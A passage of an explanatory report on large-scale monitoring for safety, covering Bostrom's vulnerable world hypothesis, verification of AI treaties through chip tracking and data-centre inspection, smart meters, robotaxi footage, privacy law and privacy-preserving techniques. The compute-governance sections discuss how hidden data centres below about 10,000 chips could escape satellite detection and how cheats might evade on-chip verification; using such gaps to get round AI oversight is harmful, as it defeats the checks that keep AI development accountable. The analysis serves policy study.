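Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

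The case for preventive policing follows from the bomb example. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die, and controls on materials fail when the materials are everywhere. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each of them could destroy a city, states would have to detect their preparations and step in before they attacked.

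He illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyzes the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, which is an assumption about future prices, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP.

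Accuracy could be a bigger obstacle than cost. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people, or one in 10,000 of the world's population. A system that wrongly picked out one person in 1,000 would imprison eight million innocent people.

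Bostrom has serious reservations about such a system. It could help a despotic government protect itself from rebellion, and even one kept on standby might come under the control of people who would misuse it. He suggests that operating it could require permission from several independent parties, but he doesn't decide whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He also notes that surveillance inside each country wouldn't stop states that want a destructive technology themselves. Restraining them would take a sufficiently strong form of global governance.

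An early reader, in a discussion of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, warned that people would report the tag as a policy recommendation although it was clearly an extreme hypothetical. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* likewise complains that critics misread Bostrom, and says he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. The claim is conditional, but Bostrom applies it to any discovery that suddenly puts mass destruction within the reach of individuals, not just to biotechnology.

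*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* instead disputes the premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development needn't continue. Having few such people helps if each can destroy only one city, but much less if one person can destroy the world, because even one in a billion would mean eight people. It is also less reassuring about AI, since somebody might run an unsafe system without wanting to hurt anyone. The second objection is stronger, because the hypothesis explicitly assumes that development continues, and governments could agree to halt a particular technology.

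### Checking chips instead of people

Whether AI needs anything like the freedom tag depends on whether its ingredients are hard to obtain, like plutonium, or easy to obtain, like glass. At present, training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the lithography machines that advanced chip factories depend on. An inspector can therefore follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre where it will be used, without knowing anything about the general public.

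The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to postpone AI that far exceeds human abilities, has drafted a treaty on this basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent in other AI chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

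Inspectors at a declared data centre could begin by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Later, servers around the world could check a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. This rough location may be enough to show that nobody has smuggled the chip abroad.

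Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The first three could eventually handle most of the verification without exposing company secrets, but they need a lot of development, and determined cheats could probably evade them today. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the simpler approach of monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world. A device there would record the traffic for later checks, so inspectors wouldn't have to trust or examine every chip. The proposal explicitly excludes undeclared computers,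 which have no such device.

### What could somebody hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that they focus more on controlling known facilities than on finding hidden ones. Yet hidden facilities are the harder problem. Satellites can identify large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive on smaller buildings.

The table combines their findings with a calculation of how long each facility would take to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The calculation assumes that each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about half its nominal maximum, and that the chips work together without losses.

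| H100s or equivalent | Power | Time to reach the limit | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 6 hours | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.3 days | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 23 days | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 7.6 months | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |
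| 16 | 0.016 MW | 4 years | Almost nothing |

Detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 chips. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but these figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out.

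The draft treaty would allow at most 16 chips, but a satellite can reliably spot a site only if it has at least 10,000. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could complete a prohibited training run in under a month.

To close the gap by searching, inspectors would have to look at far more places. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. But a hidden data centre wouldn't be identified as one, and millions of ordinary businesses use about 0.1 megawatts. To find a small site through its electricity use, someone would have to check all those businesses' power records for the steady demand typical of computers. This search would be much broader than inspecting data centres, but still much narrower than recording what everyone does.

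Sales records offer a better starting point. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, but think around a million could still be missing. That would be enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each, or 62,500 groups of 16. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, though, they would need to do this search only once, for the chips already sold.

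Baker and colleagues avoid part of the problem by considering only rules about the use of thousands of chips for several months. Smaller users are left alone, but the agreement then doesn't cover any danger from smaller systems. The share of society that inspectors have to watch therefore depends heavily on how small a dangerous system can be.

### Watching researchers and users

Better algorithms let the same chips do more, so an agreement that controls only chips will gradually weaken. The draft treaty therefore restricts some research too, which means monitoring people as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had made about half of those innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and the treaty allows 16.

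Few people would need to be monitored. Scher considers tens of thousands of researchers a reasonable estimate, or about one person in several hundred thousand. Including every software engineer would raise the number to tens of millions. Monitoring could be intense for the people it covered. The paper lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, sting operations, monitoring software on work computers and secure offices where staff can't bring their phones. According to the paper, some of these could be used for political repression without adequate safeguards, though whistleblower programmes carry little of that risk. It identifies whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as likely to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects.

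Scher includes one measure that would reach much further. If an AI can do prohibited research itself, someone has to make sure nobody asks it to, so software would examine everything users type into AI systems on monitored chips and everything the systems produce. Many AI companies already screen conversations for prohibited uses, and a person would need to read only the few that the software flagged. But the companies would have to prove to outside inspectors that they were screening everything. Because the screening would cover every user of those systems, a policy aimed at chips can still end up monitoring a very large number of people.

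### Cheaper computation and downloadable models

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a dangerous capability by two-thirds every year, one that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 1,100 in two years and fewer than 16 in six. It might then run on the graphics cards in home computers, which the analysis by Koopmanschap and Barten leaves out. The ingredients of dangerous AI would then be easier to get, more like glass than plutonium, and Bostrom's argument would apply with much more force.

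The best argument for restricting research, despite the intrusion, is that watching tens of thousands of researchers might slow the fall in AI's computing needs. Governments could then put off any decision about watching hundreds of millions of computer owners. But the delay would be worth little if a secret state project made the same discoveries or somebody published them.

Models that people have already downloaded are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, both above their proposed limit. Anyone can download either model. A ban on new training wouldn't remove existing copies, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If a model turned out to be dangerous only after its release, inspecting data centres wouldn't retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

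Governments could guard against unverified AI by searching private computers or by making it harder for the AI to do damage. Verified firewalls and databases would help against cyberattacks, whoever launched them. To reduce biological risks, Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. That would require monitoring everyone who orders DNA, rather than all computer owners.

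## What does large-scale monitoring cost, and who controls it?

Electricity companies and robotaxi operators already monitor large numbers of people for reliability or safety. Their experience is better evidence of monitoring's drawbacks than hypothetical systems such as Bostrom's freedom tag, because courts, police forces and the people being monitored have had time to react.

### What a smart meter reveals

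An electricity grid has to balance supply and demand continuously, so its operator needs a model of how much power people will use and when. A traditional meter gives one total a month. Smart meters typically take a reading every 5, 15 or 30 minutes, according to EFF, a digital-rights organisation. In Naperville, Illinois, the city's electricity company collects a reading from each home every 15 minutes, or about 2,900 a month. It keeps each reading for up to three years, so it can hold about 105,000 per home.

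The company can do most of its work without knowing what happens in a particular home. To avoid overloading a transformer that serves 50 homes, it needs their combined demand. To charge less for electricity at night, it needs two totals per home each month. To find a power cut, it needs to know which meters have stopped responding. But the company may be tempted to collect frequent readings from every home, because they can serve all these purposes and others nobody has thought of yet.

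The readings are revealing because appliances use power in distinctive patterns, and more frequent readings reveal more. A 3-kilowatt kettle that runs for four minutes stands out in readings taken every minute. In a 15-minute reading, it looks the same as an appliance that draws 0.8 kilowatts the whole time. Even so, 15-minute readings can show roughly when people get up, go out and go to bed. In tests, German researchers used readings taken every two seconds to identify the film a television was showing, which was possible because the brightness of the picture affected how much power the television used.

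Naperville residents sued the city. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that collecting the readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. The judges compared the meters with a thermal camera that police had pointed at a house to detect lamps for growing marijuana. The Supreme Court had treated the use of the camera as a search, and the meter readings were at least as revealing. The judges also rejected the argument that residents had given up their privacy by choosing to buy electricity, since they had to buy it from the city and couldn't opt out of the programme.

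The city won anyway, because the court found the search reasonable. The electricity company's staff collected the data for purposes unrelated to crime, and the city had promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. In return, residents got faster repairs after power cuts and cheaper electricity outside peak hours. The court warned that its conclusion might change if the city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to get. The ruling depends heavily on the city's rules about access, which a later council could relax.

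The Netherlands decided against making smart meters compulsory. In 2008 the Dutch government wanted to put one in every home, send detailed readings to the grid operators and penalize anyone who refused. A Tilburg University legal study, commissioned by the consumers' association, concluded that the plan would breach the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Senate refused to pass the bill in April 2009. Under a revised law two years later, households could refuse a smart meter or have its remote readings switched off. All other meters were read every two months by default, and more detailed readings generally required consent.

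Naperville's compromise did much less to protect privacy. Residents could ask for a meter without a wireless transmitter, but it recorded equally detailed data, which somebody had to collect by hand.

### Footage from driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis carry up to 29 cameras, as Neuman reports in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026). According to Waymo's privacy policy, the company records video inside the car during every trip, but sound only during calls to its support staff or when a passenger turns the microphones on. Outside microphones detect sirens, and Waymo has added safeguards to limit how much human speech they pick up.

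A robotaxi needs its outside cameras to drive, but police are interested in the footage the company keeps. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reports that police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona, had obtained search warrants for such footage by 2023. In 2025, Los Angeles police published a robotaxi's video of a hit-and-run and asked the public to help identify the driver.

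Police can use a whole fleet of self-driving cars as a searchable archive of the streets, rather than just request one car's recording. Phoenix New Times reports that detectives in Chandler, Arizona, had ruled out every matching vehicle they could find in a hit-and-run investigation. They then used a warrant to have Waymo search its database for any of its cars that had been near the collision at the time, and there was one.

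Waymo gives data to the police only after a valid legal request, usually a warrant, subpoena or court order, according to a statement in Gizmodo's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Revealed to Be Narcs*. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, described much the same policy in November 2026, according to EconoTimes's *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* (2026).

This policy protects bystanders' privacy, but it can leave crimes unsolved. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes several cases around Phoenix in which officers asked for video and never received it. In one, a passenger had even photographed the other driver's number plate. Of the 88 Waymo crashes that police recorded in the area between September 2020 and December 2024, 43 were hit-and-runs. Per mile, that is 2.4 times the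 rate for other drivers in the county, though Waymo may simply report crashes more consistently.

Waymo says it is cautious about releasing footage because of privacy. Missy Cummings, a professor who studies autonomous vehicles, suspects that companies also want to hide footage of cars braking for things that aren't there, but she offered no evidence. A company could have both motives, and outsiders can't tell which one is behind a decision to withhold footage while the company controls what is released.

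The policy restricts what the police can demand, but Waymo can still volunteer information. In July 2026, two 15-year-olds in San Mateo, California, were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from a Waymo car. Waymo's systems detected the behaviour, and the company disabled the car and called the police, who responded to a report of a firearm. Officers later released the teenagers to their parents.

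Calling the police was defensible, because a real gun could have killed somebody. Bruce Schneier, a security expert whom Neuman quotes, compares the cameras with a taxi driver's rear-view mirror, but a mirror doesn't keep a record. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, is more worried that companies could use such duties as a pretext for storing identifiable data for unspecified future purposes.

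### Searching everyone who was nearby

The US Supreme Court recently ruled on a similar kind of search. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres. Google held a record of each participating user's position, accurate to about 20 metres and updated every two minutes. According to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Google eventually gave the police three names, including that of Okello Chatrie, who was charged with the robbery.

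On June 29, 2026, the court held 6 to 3 that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search, even though it covered only about two hours and Chatrie had agreed to let Google record it. People don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", Justice Elena Kagan wrote, as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The court left open whether this warrant was valid. The ruling also dealt only with phone records, so it is unclear how far it protects a pedestrian filmed by a robotaxi on a public street.

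Google has since stopped keeping this location history on its servers and now leaves it on users' phones. That probably protects those users more than the ruling does, because Google no longer has the data to hand over, even if a judge approves a warrant.

### What the cameras prevent

These costs have to be weighed against the accidents that monitoring prevents. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver, and the evidence so far suggests that they crash much less often than people do. KJZZ (2026), a Phoenix radio station, discussed a study that found 76% fewer crashes per mile there. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) also reports that the gap between robotaxis and human drivers is widest in Phoenix. But David Kidd, one of the researchers on the study KJZZ discussed, cautioned that they had only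 64 Waymo crash reports from all the cities together, too few to show that the cars do better in Phoenix than elsewhere. The evidence that robotaxis crash less overall is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of cities.

Driving requires only the last few seconds of footage, and we can't tell from the crash figures whether a company needs to keep the rest for a week or for five years.

### Does being watched change what people do?

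People may avoid legal activities if they think somebody is watching, which legal scholars call a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because it consists of things people don't do. In 1978 Frederick Schauer, a leading theorist of the subject, called the idea's assumptions about behaviour "most likely unprovable", according to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*.

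The best-known attempt to measure the chilling effect of surveillance is a study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden about PRISM, an online surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney's *Chilling Effects* compares how often people read 48 Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects related to terrorism before and after the news, over a total of 32 months.

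Its method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend to the months before the event and another to the months after it. In its simplest form, the number of views in month t is

views(t) = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D + error

where T is the month of the event, and D is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The number c measures the immediate jump or drop, and d measures any lasting change in the trend. Penney found both an immediate drop and a change for the worse in the longer trend.

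Accounts of the size of the drop differ. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by the research group where Penney was a fellow, puts it at nearly 30%, with a larger drop for the most privacy-sensitive topics. The Cato Institute puts it at 20%. Both figures could come from the same data, depending on the baseline. For example, if monthly views rose steadily from 100 to 130 before the news and then averaged 92, they fell 20% from the earlier average of 115 but 29% from the level just before the news.

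The study's main weakness is that it depends on a single date. Motherboard's *Snowden's Surveillance Leaks Made People Less Likely to Read About Surveillance* notes that many other things can affect what people do online. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for example, would have made people read more about terrorism just before the disclosures, and some decline would probably have followed anyway. The lasting effect is also less certain than the immediate one. Earlier research on Google searches found a dip that disappeared after a few months, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. Penney still maintains that the decline was immediate and long-term, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026).

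An experiment can avoid the problem of timing by randomly choosing who is reminded of surveillance. The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff did this in 2016 and asked people whether they would discuss a political news story online. When reminded, people who accepted surveillance as necessary were less willing to express opinions they thought were unpopular. But what people tell a researcher may differ from what they do, and few rigorous studies have tested how surveillance affects everyday communication.

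All these studies are about governments watching what people read or write, so they are only weak evidence about how people behave near a delivery robot. But if there is an effect on the street, it would also distort the robot's world model. For example, if people who dislike cameras cross the road when they see the robot coming, the speeds it records would describe only the people who don't mind being filmed, and the proof would depend on that sample.

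### The people who never use the system

Unlike passengers, who can read a robotaxi company's privacy policy and take a different taxi, people on the pavement can't choose whether to be filmed. In a survey cited by Neuman, only 5% of Americans had ever ridden in a driverless car. If each of 1,000 robotaxis gives 20 rides and drives past 2,000 people a day, the fleet records 20,000 rides and films bystanders two million times a day. Bystanders benefit if the cars are safer than human drivers, but nobody has asked them whether that benefit is worth being filmed.

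Function creep makes the exchange harder to judge, because the later uses of the data are unknown when collection begins. Airports use aircraft broadcasts meant to prevent collisions to bill the aircraft's owners, and street footage could also be put to new uses. Even suspected reuse can cause trouble. During protests in Los Angeles in 2025, demonstrators vandalised Waymo cars, apparently because they thought the police could use the cars' video, though there is no evidence that the police did.

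Stored data can also leak. In December 2024, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, revealed that Volkswagen's software company had left data from about 800,000 electric cars accessible on the internet. For about 460,000 of the cars, the data included precise locations, which can show where a driver lives, works and sees a doctor. An operator can't leak footage it has already deleted, so each extra month of storage adds to the harm a single mistake can do.

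### Who owns the world model?

Strict guarantees may favour large companies. A regulator might require companies to show that at most one person in a million exceeds the assumed top speed, which takes three million measurements. A newcomer with 30,000 would then have to collect a hundred times as much data or buy it from a competitor. A public body could run a shared model instead, which would help newcomers but also put everyone's data in one place, where a government could more easily use it for other purposes.

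The owner also decides where to collect data. If the delivery company works mainly in wealthy districts, its measurements will mostly describe the people there. When it sends robots to a district with more children playing outside, the residents' safety will depend on a model built mostly from data about other districts. The residents may not know this unless the company publishes where it took its measurements.

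Dalrymple and colleagues expect quantitative guarantees to make public control easier. If developers have to quantify safety, society can demand a particular level of it. One way is to set a societal risk curve, which gives the maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each severity. For the delivery robots, a city council might permit ten bruises a year but only one serious injury in 50 years, and the councillors could debate those figures without understanding the code. The paper compares this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

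This is a good argument for publishing specifications, even if the data have to stay secret, but it is less convincing for world models. Anyone can question a published top speed for people of 9 m/s, but without the measurements, nobody outside the company can check how often people exceed it. Publishing the raw footage would allow that check but would sacrifice the privacy of everyone filmed.

An independent auditor could examine the data in confidence. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wants outside firms to check AI systems in this way, but its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that they are still a small part of the market. To confirm a failure rate of one in a million independently, the auditor would also have to repeat all three million measurements, which would double the monitoring.

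It is more practical for an auditor to test the operator's sensors and check how the operator selected and counted its measurements. The public then has to trust the auditor, who has to trust some of the operator's records. Democratic control of the world model is therefore possible without publishing the data, but it is much less direct than control of the specification.

### The law in late 2026

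European Union law both requires monitoring and limits it. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must collect and analyse relevant data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, in proportion to the risk. This duty may not affect some operators for some time. Most rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Driverless cars come mostly under separate vehicle legislation.

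By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. They also mustn't keep the data in identifiable form for longer than they need it, or reuse it for an incompatible purpose. Before starting large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area, an operator must assess the risks to people's rights.

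An operator can often comply with both laws, because the AI Act requires relevant data, not all available data. The delivery company could record how many people exceeded 9 m/s and delete the video. The GDPR doesn't apply to properly anonymous counts. The conflict is harder to avoid when engineers don't yet know which details matter. After an unexplained near miss, they may need original footage that the company has already deleted.

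Britain has its own version of the GDPR but no general law on the safety of the most capable AI systems. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 18, 2026) identifies ten gaps. Developers don't have to report incidents or provide evidence of safety before release, no independent body routinely verifies their claims, and the government lacks the power to halt a deployment. The committee also wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, much as Dalrymple and colleagues propose for safety specifications.

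Most of these gaps concern what developers know and do, so a government could close them without collecting more data about the public. Incident reporting is a partial exception, because a useful report may have to describe the people who were hurt. The committee also suggests a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people harmed by AI.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is more concerned about the people being monitored. It heard evidence of systems that scan faces in public places without consent. It found the law patchy, with many regulators but none that co-ordinates the others, so some people harmed by AI can't get redress. The government doesn't have to accept either report's recommendations.

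### Was Naperville's monitoring proportionate?

European courts often judge whether an intrusion on privacy is proportionate by asking whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the remaining harm. The Seventh Circuit also weighed benefits against harms, but it didn't examine in detail whether the city could have managed with less data.

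Naperville's smart meters easily pass the first two parts of the test, because keeping the electricity on is a legitimate aim and the meters help achieve it. It is less clear whether the city needs so much detail from every home for so long.

| Benefit | What the city collects | What might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finding power cuts | A reading from each home every 15 minutes | A signal that a meter has lost power |
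| Cheaper electricity outside peak hours | The same | A total for each price band, added up inside the meter |
| Avoiding overloads | The same | Combined demand at each transformer |
| Fewer visits by meter readers | The same | One remote reading per bill |

The city could reply that the alternatives cost money, since they may require different meters and extra sensors on transformers. It could also say that detailed records help to settle billing disputes and forecast demand. Both points are reasonable, because a less intrusive method has to be practical. But billing disputes usually concern the last few months, and forecasts can use totals for a whole neighbourhood.

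On these facts, the city has a fairly good case for taking 15-minute readings and keeping them until customers have had time to check their bills. Its case for storing them for three years is weak, especially when residents can't refuse and the records show when they are at home.

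## Can safety be checked without collecting the data?

An electricity meter that totals the use in each price band lets the electricity company bill customers without learning when they boiled a kettle. To find hidden AI systems, Omohundro proposed sensor networks that provably transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation, which takes the same idea much further. With such sensors, the delivery company could check the speed of every passer-by and learn only that someone had exceeded the limit in its proof. Omohundro gave no design, but engineers and cryptographers have already built several of the parts.

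### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) introduces the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that enforce rules about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is an old example, because its handler learns whether a bag contains explosives without seeing what else is in it.

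Such arrangements are hard to make because anyone who receives a copy of data can reuse it, which Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. Sharing one fact without revealing others is also hard. A doorman who only needs to know whether a customer is over 18 sees the whole driving licence, and a robot that only needs the distance to a pedestrian also records the pedestrian's face. A trusted overseer could look at the data on everyone's behalf, but the overseer would also need oversight.

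The paper divides the task into five parts. For a robot that reports people moving faster than its model assumes, they would be:

- Input privacy: the company can use the speeds without seeing the video.
- Output privacy: nobody can work back from the reports to a particular person.
- Input verification: the council can check that the readings came from a genuine sensor.
- Output verification: the council can check that the software calculated the result correctly.
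- Flow governance: the company can't change the arrangement alone.

None of the techniques below provides all five.

### An alarm in every new car

The simplest technique is to process the data at the sensor and send out only an alarm. The European Union has required a system that works this way, called eCall, in new types of car and van since March 2018. When a car's sensors detect a serious crash, for example because an airbag has gone off, eCall dials the emergency number and sends the time, the car's position and its direction of travel. According to the European Commission's *The interoperable EU-wide eCall*, the system's SIM card is dormant until then, and the equipment was expected to cost less than €100 per car.

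The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2015/758* (2015) lets a car's emergency-call unit store only the car's last three locations, and nobody outside may access them before a crash. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/79* (2017) calls for a test that emergency call centres can't communicate with the unit before something triggers it. This is close to what Omohundro wants, although the evidence is a test rather than a proof.

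False alarms are the main problem. They make up about 80% of eCalls in Finland, according to the transport agency Traficom. The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) reports a lower share for Britain, where most false alarms came from people pressing the button. About a third of the automatic calls were also false, and each one disclosed the location of a car that didn't need help.

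A system that keeps so little data is also hard to evaluate. The Commission had predicted at least 4% fewer road deaths. Researchers working for Traficom estimated that eCall prevented about one death in Finland between 2019 and 2023, when few cars had it. They had to combine emergency call records, rescue statistics, crash investigators' data and interviews to get even that figure, and they couldn't identify any accident in which eCall had saved a life.

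Local processing works well for measuring the current state and checking that the model still holds, which are two of the four kinds of world monitoring. The delivery robot could measure speeds on board and send a message only when somebody exceeds the limit. Local processing helps less with building the model, because engineers have to decide what the device should look for before they have seen much data.

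### Two satellites that keep their secrets

Sometimes the necessary data belong to several parties who don't want to show them to each other. Secure computation lets the parties calculate a joint result without sharing their data with each other.

Suppose three delivery companies counted 12, 5 and 30 people moving faster than 9 m/s and want to know the total without sharing their counts. The first company splits its 12 into three random-looking numbers, 431, 705 and 876, which add up to 2,012, and everyone agrees to ignore the thousands. It keeps one number and gives one to each competitor. The others do the same. Each company adds up the three numbers it now holds and publishes the result. The three published results add up to the total, 47, again ignoring the thousands. A single piece of a competitor's count is a random number, so it reveals nothing about that count.

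However, the total can reveal a company's count. If the first two companies share their counts, they can subtract their combined 17 from the total of 47 and learn that the third counted 30.

Satellite operators have a more urgent use for this, because they need to avoid collisions but don't want to reveal how good their sensors are. The American defence research agency DARPA asked cryptographers to work on the problem in 2010, according to Scientific American. *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that can calculate the chance of a collision in a few minutes on a laptop.

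Brandon, Stillman and colleagues (2026), in *The Final Security Frontier*, ran a related calculation on radiation-tolerant hardware of the kind satellites can carry. In it, one satellite works out how to steer around another. Anyone can observe both positions, but the second satellite keeps secret a matrix describing the uncertainty in its position, which could reveal what sensors it has. The calculation took 7.38 seconds, well within the strictest limit of 30 seconds.

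Here too, the result could reveal private data, because the first satellite supplied or already knows almost everything else in the formula and could work back from its steering command to the secret matrix. Brandon and colleagues therefore add a small random error to the command. They consider errors of 1–5% acceptable because some thrusters are no more accurate than that.

The 7.38-second time also depends on both satellites following the rules, though they may still try to learn more than they should. In a second task, where three satellites inspect an object, protecting against participants that break the rules raised the time from 0.28 to 2.7 seconds.

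Satellites can wait for a secure computation to finish because they move slowly relative to each other. A delivery robot on a pavement has to react within 0.1 seconds, so secure computation is more useful there for building the model than for making decisions in real time. A newcomer with 30,000 speed measurements could use it to pool them with its competitors' measurements without anyone handing over their records.

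### Proving a statement and nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green one, and Ben, who is colour-blind, thinks they are identical. Ben holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

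*Blockchain Based Zero-Knowledge Proof of Location in IoT* (2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to a device's location. In such a proof, an honest prover can always convince the verifier that a true statement is true, a dishonest prover can almost never convince it of a false one, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

Twenty rounds of questions take time. *ZAPS* (2025), a scheme for identifying drones while keeping their flight paths private, notes that a drone would have to hover longer during the exchange and use more energy. Newer methods, known as zk-SNARKs, put the whole proof into one short message.

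*ZK-SenseLM* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to wireless sensing, which detects people by how they disturb radio signals. The operator can prove that a registered model made a decision, using an approved threshold and signals received in a stated period, without revealing the signals. Such proofs mainly help with inspection. For example, a city council could confirm that the delivery robots' approved software had produced every speed report, without seeing any video or the company's code.

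The computation and time that zero-knowledge proofs require depend heavily on the size of the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated the proofs for small AI models, but that for the largest ones the extra computation and delay are orders of magnitude too great for commercial use. None of the four vendors it examined sells the technology.

### Sealed chips and slow cables

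Nvidia's H100 AI chip contains a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the chip's owner can't look into. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that a developer could use one to prove facts about its work to a regulator without revealing the model or its training data. The paper says this use still needs research and development.

Confidential safety evaluations using secure hardware have worked on a small scale. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran them with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software organisation. Both sides can read the evaluation program beforehand, and the hardware then runs exactly that program without leaking its inputs. But everyone has to trust the chip and its manufacturer, which a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require.

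Inspectors can check some things without cryptography. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors need to check and monitor the cables, but they don't need to see the code. For narrow questions, such as whether a data centre is running a large training run, this seems more promising than waiting for proofs about frontier models to become practical.

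### How much accuracy does privacy cost?

Differential privacy protects people when somebody publishes statistics about them. The publisher adds random noise, so that the result would have been almost as likely if any one person had been missing from the data. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and any set of results S,

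Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here ε sets the strength of the privacy protection and is unrelated to a world model's error rate. When ε is 0.1, including a particular person's record makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

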